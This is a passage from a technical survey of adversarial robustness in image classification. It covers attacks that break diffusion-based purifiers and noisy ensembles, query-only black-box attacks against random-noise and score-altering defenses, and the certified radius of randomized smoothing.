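|---|---|---|
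| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The choice of attack also mattered. With the surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure 63.60% accuracy, 17 points more than PGD did.

Attacks with better gradients reversed two earlier conclusions about how to improve a purifier. GDMP steers each denoising step toward the input image to preserve its content. Under the identity approximation, this steering hardly affected accuracy. Under the surrogate attack, GDMP kept 38.44% accuracy without steering, 24.06% with one kind of steering and 6.88% with another. Steering toward the input image probably also restores the attacker's changes.

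In Lee and Kim's test, putting a purifier in front of a strong adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, whereas Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together. Lee and Kim's improved purifier, which runs eight rounds of noise and denoising, raised accuracy from 46.84% to 55.82%, but an adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.01% under PGD.

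Li and colleagues computed exact gradients by checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, and neither doubling the number of steps to 400 nor doubling the draws to 40 lowered it further. A single deterministic denoising step gave about as much robust accuracy as 100 such steps (41.41% compared with 41.21%), so the many steps that make DiffPure slow add little robustness in this deterministic version.

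### One purification or many

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in earlier programs that were supposed to compute exact gradients. Because of rounding, some programs ran the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times when computing the gradient than when purifying the image. Others left out the part of the gradient that flows through the steering in defenses like GDMP. Most also averaged too few noise draws because they processed them one at a time. Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and processed the draws in parallel.

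They also counted successful attacks differently. Earlier studies usually purified the finished adversarial image once and checked the label, which ignores an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also warned in *DiffHammer* that a single check underestimates this risk.

The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on the gradients and on the rule for success. The last two rows use a larger classifier than the first two.

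| Study | Gradients and attack | The attacker succeeds if | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint, AutoAttack | One purification fails | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate, PGD, 200 steps | One purification fails | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, 10 steps | One purification fails | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, 20 steps | Any of 20 final purifications fails | 30.86% |
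| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack, up to 100 steps | Any of 10 purifications fails at any step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack, up to 100 steps | Most of 10 purifications fail | 39.45% |

Several groups therefore agree on 46% to 48% when the defender purifies once, and most of the drop below that comes from the stricter rules. The 17.19% figure probably understates DiffPure's robustness, because an attack of 100 steps with ten purifications at each step gives the defense up to 1,000 chances to fail. Even if an image had only a 0.5% error rate per purification and the attack did nothing to raise it, at least one error would occur in 1,000 purifications 99% of the time. The 39.45% figure, from a majority vote, better measures the robustness of a defender who purifies each image ten times.

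Better gradients still lowered accuracy substantially when the decision rule stayed the same. Under the any-of-ten rule, an earlier attack with supposedly exact gradients had left 36.91% accuracy, more than twice what the corrected attack left. Under the majority vote, accuracy was 72.27% with the identity approximation and 39.45% with exact gradients. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure kept between 29.69% and 32.81% accuracy under a majority vote over eight purifications.

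Correct gradients turned out to matter more than specialized attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of standard attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory requirements and randomness, and adds a separate loss at every denoising step. DiffHammer concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool, because averaging gradients over all of them can obscure the useful direction. With correct gradients, DiffHammer fooled DiffPure on only three more images out of 256 than the standard attack did. On one ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 42.21% under DiffAttack and 32.81% under the standard attack.

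Kassis and colleagues explain these results with a theorem stating that a gradient attack acts on the denoiser as well as the classifier. The denoiser is a neural network with its own weaknesses, so an attacker can search for an image that the denoiser turns into one from the wrong class. The theorem describes what the attack optimizes but does not predict how often it succeeds, so the evidence against DiffPure comes from the experiments.

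### Smooth attacks and newer purifiers

An L∞ attack typically changes neighbouring pixels in different directions, and added noise partly hides such fine patterns. Kassis and colleagues therefore built a low-frequency attack, which smooths its changes with filters that it adjusts separately for each pixel. The altered image must stay below an LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the original, but there is no limit on the change to any single pixel. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person.

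Under this attack, DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and none on ImageNet with a vote over eight. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network placed behind the purifier did no better, at 0.78%. These figures are not directly comparable with the results at 8/255, because the attack may change some colour values by more than that. They are still evidence against the claim that DiffPure resists kinds of attack that adversarial training misses.

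MimicDiffusion, a later design, builds the output from pure noise and uses the received image only to steer the process. Its originally reported accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 92.67%. A gradient through the steering requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default, so the original test unintentionally lacked a meaningful gradient. With the gradient restored, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 25.78% under a majority vote.

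*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) proposes a purifier that controls how much of the input's frequency content it keeps, and describes an adaptive attack that uses the surrogate gradients of Lee and Kim. *TARO* (2026) includes the low-frequency attack in its tests, with 20 draws per step. In those tests, DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a defense with a single denoising step both fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The paper's own purifier remained substantially more robust, but its designers ran the test themselves, using an attack built for older purifiers.

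It is hard to know when an attack on a purifier has reached full strength. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, which tests defenses on web pages given to AI agents, used exact gradients and then extended the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points under one diffusion purifier and by another 15 under a second. On ten pages, accuracy was still 30% and 35% under the two purifiers when the budget was raised to 128/255, which is enough to turn any page uniform grey. Unless an agent can score that well by guessing, the attack had not reached full strength.

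### Combining noisy copies at several resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) trained the classifier to combine several noisy copies of an image, without a separate repair model. For CIFAR-10, the defense resizes the image to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side. It adds noise to each version, scales it back to full size and adds noise again, along with small random shifts and changes in colour and contrast. The classifier receives all four versions stacked together.

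The defense also reads predictions from several layers inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, its middle layers often still respond as they would to a dog. They combined the layers with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps one badly fooled layer from deciding the result:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of its scores.
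2. Subtract each class's highest score across the layers from all scores for that class.
3. For each class, take the median or another middle-ranked score, and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" the scores (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 12). The average is higher for "car" because of the third layer. After the first step, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−12, 0), and the second step changes nothing because each class's highest score is already 0. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so CrossMax outputs "dog".

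Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the model produced changes people could recognize as features of the target class. Earlier researchers had seen such changes in robust networks, so the changes seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

### How the masking came to light

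In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its released code and found several signs of masking. They plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one of which led toward a known adversarial example. The surface had many sharp spikes, where a gradient attack can get stuck. Fixing the random choices or averaging the loss over many draws made the surface much smoother, although small spikes remained.

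They also tested whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. They replaced the network's last layer and retrained it so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should always find one, but the original attack did so only 60% of the time.

CrossMax also made the defense harder to attack, because it takes each class's final score from one middle-ranked layer, and that layer can change whenever the attack alters the ranking. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting inputs on the original defense. Its accuracy fell sharply, so CrossMax had been preventing attacks from finding adversarial examples that worked against it.

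The table gives accuracy on 100 test images after each addition to the attack, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

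Combining this attack with a second one, which also started with a larger perturbation budget and gradually reduced it, lowered robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. Both attacks used existing techniques. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking the version without CrossMax, not from averaging over the randomness. The tests covered the released models, but not the larger or adversarially trained ones in the original paper.

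The evaluation initially contained an error, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous stage's output, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. In the corrected study, one program saves the adversarial images and a separate one checks them against the original images and the defense. The same procedure would catch this mistake in other evaluations.

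### Filters trained to disagree

Averaging gradients works because different random draws of a defense share many weaknesses. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tried to train those shared weaknesses away. Their defense places one of several small learned filters in front of an ordinary classifier, which stays unchanged. Each filter adds a correction to the image:

f(x) = x + Conv( ReLU( Conv(x) ) ).

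The two convolutions operate on 3 × 3 pixel windows, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The main experiments use four such filters, each with fewer than 900 parameters.

Training keeps accuracy high on clean images and on images attacked using the classifier without a filter. It also penalizes agreement between the filters' gradients, measured as the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients through two filters. This value is 1 if the gradients point along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles.

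The theory behind DRIFT covers an attacker who builds an example against one filter and hopes it works on the others. An attacker who averages the gradients of all the filters has an easier task. If four gradients are equal in length and at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each. A small step along this average raises the loss for all four filters, half as fast as a step aimed at one filter would raise that filter's loss. Disagreement among so few filters should slow the attack, but it does not rule out a change that fools them all.

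Guesmi and Shafique tested DRIFT on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and 40 attack steps, with gradients averaged over the filters.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66% | 53.78% | 50.12% |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96% | 50.40% | 49.66% |
| DeiT-S | 82.42% | 48.15% | 47.97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48% | 56.74% | 54.90% |

When the attack also approximated the filters as the identity function to compute gradients, accuracy on ResNet-v2 under PGD was higher, at 60.19%. This figure overstates the defense's strength because the filters are differentiable, so the attacker doesn't need the approximation.

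The separation terms account for nearly all the robustness in these tests. Without them, ResNet-v2 kept only 3.70% accuracy under the adaptive PGD attack, although it resisted attackers unaware of the defense just as well. The terms may have made the model truly more robust, or they may only have trained the defense to disrupt this particular attack.

The comparison with other defenses is of limited use. In it, an adversarially trained ResNet-v2 kept 3.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas Nie and colleagues list 37.89% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the same perturbation budget. Its AutoAttack figures for DiffPure match those from 2022, but later attacks had already reduced DiffPure's accuracy further.

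Guesmi and Shafique also checked for gradient masking, but the checks were weak. They compared the computed gradient with the measured change in loss along random directions and found a typical difference of 0.005 to 0.008. The gradient's typical length was 1.67, which gives a slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction in an image with about 150,000 colour values. The difference was therefore as large as the slope. They also used the identity approximation in this check, so it provides little evidence about the exact gradient.

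Their plot of the loss was smooth, but it covered an L2 distance of only 3/255 along each of two random directions, assuming the directions had unit length, as is usual. An attack at 4/255 in L∞ can move an image about 500 times that distance. By contrast, the plot that exposed masking in the multi-resolution defense extended toward an adversarial example.

All of DRIFT's figures come from its designers, and 40 attack steps is few compared with tests of earlier random defenses. The accuracy of the tuned version of BaRT kept falling for more than a thousand steps. Zhang and colleagues used several hundred steps with up to 100 draws per step, and Lee and Kim used 200 steps with 20 draws per step. An attack on DRIFT may need fewer steps, because an attacker who knows its four filters can compute the average gradient exactly with four passes. A stronger test of a thousand steps with the exact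 average would require 4,000 gradients per image, the same number that Lee and Kim used on DiffPure, and each would take far less computation because DRIFT has no denoising steps.

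## Experiments with attackers who can only send queries

Many classifiers run behind an online service that returns only an answer for each image. An attacker who has no copy of the network must pay for every query, and the operator may notice thousands of nearly identical images. Because averaging out noise takes repeated queries, even noise too weak to stop a white-box attack can make this kind of attack expensive.

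### How query attacks work

An attacker who receives scores usually tries to lower the margin

F(x) = (score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class),

which becomes negative once the network mislabels the image. Natural evolution strategies (NES) is an attack that estimates the gradient of F by testing random directions. The attacker draws a list u of standard normal numbers, one for each colour value, moves the image by a small step m along u and computes

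g = u · ( F(x + m·u) − F(x) ) / m.

Directions that raise F get a positive weight and directions that lower it get a negative one, so the average of many estimates points along the gradient. The attacker steps in the opposite direction and projects the image back into the perturbation budget, as in PGD. The Bandit attack needs fewer queries because it reuses estimates from earlier steps and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

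The Square attack uses random search, so it needs no gradient. It changes a square patch at a random position and keeps the change only if F falls. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, changing each colour value by at most 0.05 and using 115 queries on average.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker can use the Boundary attack, a random walk from a misclassified image toward the original. Its successor, HopSkipJump, uses binary search to find the point where the label changes and estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby points.

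All these attacks compare the model's answers for nearly identical images. Random noise makes that comparison unreliable, while rounding and JPEG do not. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) cites a 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues in which random defenses resisted query attacks better than other types did. Randomness may therefore matter more against query attacks than against attackers unaware of the defense.

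### Why weak noise disturbs small steps

Suppose the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every colour value at each query. Over short distances, F is nearly linear. The attacker's step then changes F by m · (u·∇F), which typically has size m‖∇F‖. The two queries also receive different noise, s·v₁ and s·v₂, which changes the measured difference by s · (v₁ − v₂)·∇F. The variances of the two draws add, so this disturbance typically has size √2 · s‖∇F‖. Dividing the disturbance by the effect of the step gives

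noise / signal = √2 · s / m.

The length of the gradient cancels, so the ratio does not depend on how steep F is. With s = 0.02 and m = 0.001, the noise is 28 times as large as the signal. Averaging M repetitions of both queries divides the noise by √M, so the attacker needs M = 2s²/m² = 800 repetitions, or 1,600 queries, to bring the ratio down to one for a single direction. The usual limit in these experiments, 10,000 queries, would cover six directions in an image with 3,072 colour values.

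A larger step lowers the ratio without extra queries. At m = 0.01, the ratio is 2.8 and eight repetitions are enough. But F is less nearly linear over a longer step, which adds a different error to the estimate.

Repeating queries is also a poor way to estimate a gradient. Even without noise, one random direction reveals little about a gradient with 3,072 components, so the attacker has to average over many directions anyway. If the attacker has N pairs of queries and tests each direction M times, the squared error of the estimate is roughly proportional to

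( M + 2s²/m² ) / N,

which is smallest when M = 1. Testing new directions averages out both the noise and the arbitrary choice of directions, while repetition averages out only the noise.

Averaging over several noisy copies makes the attack easier, as Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. If the service averaged the scores of 16 copies, the ratio of 28 would drop to 7. Voting can improve accuracy under noise, but it removes some of the randomness that hinders this attacker.

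### Small noise against label-only attacks

Byun and colleagues proposed Small Noise Defense, which adds weak Gaussian noise to each incoming image and leaves the network unchanged. In their CIFAR-10 tests, four label-only attacks tried to fool a ResNet-20 using perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 1.0. Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, and GeoDA treats the boundary as nearly flat. The table gives each attack's success rate after 10,000 queries.

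| Defense | Clean accuracy | Boundary | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.34% | 84.6% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| Input noise of 0.001 | 91.33% | 61.3% | 23.4% | 81.9% | 12.2% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 90.57% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 22.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise layers | 83.40% | 19.8% | 18.7% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| Parametric noise injection | 85.15% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 20.6% | 20.4% |

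Input noise of 0.01 protects about as well as noise layers, but it lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, while noise layers lower it by eight points. Input noise works because label-only attacks stay close to the class boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.001 changed the label of about 22% of the images the attacks sent and 0.2% of clean images. For noise of 0.01, the figures were 25% and 2.1%.

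The same mechanism explains why the Boundary attack failed on the noise layers that Dziedzic and Krishnan tested. The attack keeps a step whenever the network still returns a wrong label. One misleading noise draw can make it accept a step back into the region of the correct class, and it continues from there. Its failure shows that the network's answers were unreliable, but not that adversarial examples were farther from the original input.

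Some successes in the table probably involved no attack, because the rates include images that the defended network misclassifies from the start. Sign-OPT's success rate against noise layers was 18.7% after both 2,000 and 10,000 queries. Doubling the input noise to 0.02 raised Sign-OPT's success rate from 22.8% to 26.6%, while clean accuracy fell to 87.56%.

Byun and colleagues ran three label-only and three score-based attacks on 250 ImageNet images, with an L2 budget of 5 and 20,000 queries. Noise of 0.01 reduced the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.13% to 75.47%. With random resizing and padding, the average success rate was 22.5%. But the researchers mostly kept the published settings for the score-based attacks and did not increase the step sizes to counter the noise. They also left out the Square attack.

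### Attackers who adjust their steps

Qin and colleagues let the attacker choose the step size and found that weak noise was a much less reliable defense. When the noise and the step were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with a noise-to-signal ratio of only 1.4. But attackers cannot keep enlarging the step, because on ImageNet, increasing it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

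Their theory depends on the ratio s/m too. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs to reach a point where the gradient is small. The bound grows in proportion to

( s/m + √2/2 )².

At s/m = 20, the upper bound on queries is about 860 times as large as without noise, close to the 800 repetitions in the simpler calculation. But the attack may need fewer queries than the bound allows, so the bound cannot establish that the defense works. The theorem on random search has the same weakness, because it gives a maximum but no minimum for how often noise makes the attacker misjudge a step.

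The experiments are therefore the main evidence. Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repetitions for each attack on a wide CIFAR-10 network. Attacks could change each colour value by at most 0.05 and send at most 10,000 queries. The table converts their reported failure rates to success rates. SignHunter, one of the attacks, estimates only the sign of each gradient component.

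| Defense | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.60% | 95.0% | 52.2% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Fine-tuning on noisy images | 91.72% | 59.3% | 88.4% | 97.3% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.40% | 48.4% | 15.9% | 59.3% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 52.4% | 50.1% |
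| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.40% | 15.8% | 10.9% | 26.3% | 27.0% |

Without any training, noise of 0.02 lowers clean accuracy by three points and leaves NES and Square almost as successful as before. The noise has little effect on Square because Square takes large steps. At the setting Dashtbani and colleagues used, its first patches cover 5% of the image. Changing those values by the full budget of 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 0.6, compared with 0.055 for an NES step with m = 0.001.

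Fine-tuning on noisy images lets the defender add stronger noise without losing too much accuracy. It provides most of the protection against NES, whose success rate falls to 59.3% even without noise at test time. Fine-tuning gives little protection against the other three attacks unless the defender also adds the noise.

Test-time noise also helps an adversarially trained network resist query-only attackers. On CIFAR-10, it roughly halved the Square attack's success rate and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where Square's success rate fell from 84.1% to 61.4% and clean accuracy fell from 61.60% to 58.15%.

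### The price of averaging

An adaptive attacker can query each image several times and combine the results. Byun and colleagues gave HopSkipJump the most frequent label from T queries of each image. Against noise of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, its success rate rose from 22.7% with 10,000 single queries to 46.6% with T = 20 and 200,000 queries. Using 200,000 queries without repetition gave 31.0%, so voting helped at that scale. When the total was limited to 10,000 queries, however, T = 5 lowered the success rate to 18.2%. Ten votes per image raised the Boundary attack's success rate from 20.0% to 32.9% with ten times as many queries, but did not help Sign-OPT or GeoDA.

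Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging cannot fully recover the original scores, because a neural network is not linear. Their example is the function F(x) = x·x, whose average rises by d · s² under noise, where d is the number of colour values. This increase is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another. Averaging would therefore work in this example, although a neural network may behave less simply.

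In a related argument, Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited value. Their bound for averaged attacks includes the term 2s²/(m²M), which equals one at M = 800 repetitions when s/m = 20, and other terms that remain however often the attacker repeats a query. Those remaining terms probably reflect a loose bound, because an attacker with unlimited averaging is running an ordinary attack on the noise-averaged score, which is at least as smooth as the original.

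In experiments with noise of 0.02 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries, repeating each query ten times raised the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 87.9%. For NES with a step of 0.001, repetition raised the success rate by only four points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by two on ImageNet. These results fit the calculation that repetition helps little when an attacker estimates gradients, as NES does. It helps random search attacks such as Square more, because one misleading comparison can make them keep a patch that sets the attack back.

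Dashtbani and colleagues averaged the scores in the Square attack over 1 to 100 repetitions, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The table gives success rates against several random defenses, including their own random logit scaling.

| Defense | 1 query | 10 queries | 25 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise of 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
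| Input noise of 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Noise on internal features | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Noise on the scores | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

According to Dashtbani and colleagues' summary, Square reaches almost 80% success against input noise with ten repetitions. But part of the increase comes from using up to 10,000 queries instead of 1,000, since the attack had 1,000 steps in both cases. In the paper's main test, Square without averaging also had 10,000 queries and succeeded 89.8% of the time against noise of 0.01 and 79.0% against noise of 0.02. Averaging showed a clear advantage only at 25 repetitions. The later decline probably occurred because 10,000 queries allow only 100 steps with 100 repetitions each.

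In 2024, Nguyen Hung-Quang and colleagues proposed defending against query attacks by adding noise to a network's internal features. Dashtbani and colleagues report that noise on the output of the next-to-last layer improves robustness. On the ResNet-18, this noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.64 points, compared with 3.44 for input noise of 0.02, and held the ordinary Square attack to 70.9% with 10,000 queries. The defender has to tune the noise for each network, and the best values ranged from 0.35 to 3.0. The method seems to offer a better trade-off than input noise, but averaging defeats it as well.

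### Defenses that change the scores instead

The averaging results come from a paper that advocates a competing defense, random logit scaling, which multiplies all the network's scores by a random positive number before the service returns them. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a factor of 0.5 changes these to 0.55 and 0.45, and a factor of 10 to 0.98 and 0.02. The attacker sees large jumps in the margin that are unrelated to the image. Scaling never changes the ranking of the classes, so clean accuracy stays the same, but the reported confidence becomes less trustworthy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%, depending on the range of the factor.

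With 10,000 queries and no averaging, Square succeeded 43.1% of the time when the scaling factor ranged up to 1,000, about half its success rate against input noise. This comparison may be biased toward the new defense, because input noise can change the label and scaling cannot. If a test counts the first wrong answer as a success, an attack that sends thousands of queries has many chances to succeed through noise alone.

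Averaging raised the success rate against scaling to more than 70%, but an attacker may not need to average. In the setting that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the service returns scores that have all been multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the attacker divides one difference between scores by another. For scores of 6, 4 and 1, the ratio (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) is 0.4 whatever the factor. An attacker could minimize such a ratio instead of F and compare inputs exactly with one query each. They did not test this attack. It would be harder if the service returned probabilities, because a large factor can make all but one of them round to zero.

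Deterministic changes to the scores also have weaknesses. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a defense from 2022, alters the scores so that the attacker's objective rises and falls like a sine wave, which traps the search in false minima. Dashtbani and colleagues broke it with the Pendulum attack, which reverses direction after a set number of steps without progress. With a limit of ten steps, Square's success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

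*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposed another deterministic defense. It changes the class probabilities by a limited amount, without changing the top class, so that the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one. With at most 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of images against this defense, compared with 47.3% under random logit scaling and 80.5% under input noise of 0.01.

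The inferred direction is still useful to the attacker. During Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, it differed from the true direction by an average of 25 to 28 degrees. The probability that a small random step helps according to one gradient but not the other is the angle between the gradients divided by 180 degrees, or about 15% here. Most comparisons would still be correct, so a limit of 1,000 queries may be too low to show whether the defense stops the attack or only delays it.

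Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer. Averaging ten answers gave 24.0% success and Pendulum gave 30.1%, both below the 33.8% that the ordinary Square attack reached on the same model. Averaging cannot help against a deterministic defense, because repeating a query returns the same answer. Pendulum exploits the sine-shaped objective of a different defense. Neither attack was designed for gradient confusion, so the defense has not yet been tested against a strong adaptive attack.

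Random logit scaling and gradient confusion both leave the predicted label unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack as if there were no defense. Label-only attacks usually take more queries than attacks that use the scores, but HopSkipJump still fooled Byun and colleagues' undefended ImageNet network on 99.6% of images within 20,000 queries. Input noise, unlike these two defenses, does interfere with label-only attacks.

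### Attackers who do not depend on queries

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute gradients and simulate the noise any number of times without querying the service. The defense then no longer benefits from increasing the number of queries an attack needs, and it protects the model only to the extent that it moves the class boundary. Noise of 0.01 or 0.02 added to an unchanged network barely moves that boundary. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that noise this weak does not prevent white-box attacks.

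Transfer attacks also avoid the noisy comparisons. Qin and colleagues did not test them, arguing that an attacker can rarely obtain the target model's training data. But the Subspace attack, which Byun and colleagues tested on ImageNet, needs only substitute networks trained on a small, separate set of photographs. It uses these networks' gradients to choose which directions to query.

The Subspace attack succeeded on every image without a defense, on 74.0% with random resizing and padding, and on 61.2% with input noise of 0.01. With the noise, raising the number of queries from 5,000 to 10,000 or 20,000 did not increase the success rate. Adversarial training alone left a success rate of 81.6%, and adding the noise reduced it to 42.4%. Many of these successes were on images that the adversarially trained network had misclassified before the attack. Excluding those images, the success rate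 was 55.6% with adversarial training alone and 16.4% with the noise added.

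## Mathematical guarantees for classifiers that vote over noisy copies

A proof can rule out every attack within a stated distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Randomized smoothing gave the first such proofs for networks large enough to classify ImageNet. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Earlier defenses also voted over noisy copies, but smoothing uses stronger noise, a network trained on that noise, and thousands of copies.

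### From privacy to robustness

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from a theory about publishing results from a database without revealing any single record. A differentially private algorithm adds enough noise that changing one record hardly changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its colour values as the records. For an image x, an attack δ of limited size and any set S of outputs, privacy requires

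P(output for x is in S) ≤ e^τ · P(output for x + δ is in S) + ρ.

The numbers τ and ρ limit how much the output may change. Applying the inequality to the leading class and to its competitors shows that no attack of that size can change the label if

(average score of the leading class) > e^(2τ) · (highest average score of another class) + (1 + e^τ) · ρ.

Lecuyer and colleagues' defense, PixelDP, uses Laplace noise against attacks measured in the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes, and Gaussian noise against L2 attacks. The noise can be added to the image or after an early layer, because any computation on a private output stays private. When the noise is added after a layer, training could enlarge the values that reach it until the noise had no meaningful effect, so PixelDP sets a fixed limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change in the image. Internal noise without such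 a limit, as in the noise layers of Dziedzic and Krishnan's benchmark, provides no guarantee.

For ImageNet, PixelDP put the noise in a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, placed in front of an existing Inception network. PixelDP reached 60% certified accuracy on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks of up to 0.1. Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under any change shorter than r. The noise lowered clean accuracy on the two datasets by 8.5 and 9.2 points.

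### The radius and its worst case

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the privacy argument with one that gives the largest possible radius. They start from any base classifier f and define the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ),

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every colour value. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

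R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. With the same numbers, the best radius from the privacy condition is about 0.28.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would make smoothing fail soonest. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies of x "frog". It may mislabel the other 1%, and the worst f places those errors where they do the most damage once the attacker has moved the image by δ. These are the points that the noise around x + δ reaches much more often than the noise around x. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst errors therefore fill everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. With this boundary, the probability of "frog" after the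 attack is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, the probability of the top class under noise falls from 99% to 91% when the attacker moves the image by 0.5, to 63% at a distance of 1, and to 50% at 1.16. For any other base classifier with the same pA, this probability is at least as high at each distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that pA and pB alone cannot certify a larger radius, because a base classifier with a flat boundary could always have produced those values.

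When pB = 1 − pA, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance from an input to an ordinary network's nearest error. Attacks on such a network sometimes find errors closer than the estimate, but for the smoothed classifier the expression gives a guaranteed minimum distance.

If the boundary is flat, g gives every image the same label as f. The vote improves robustness only where the boundary curves or where small regions of a wrong class protrude toward the image, because the noise averages over them. The formula can also greatly underestimate robustness. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same label everywhere, although the formula certifies only a radius close to zero.

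### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

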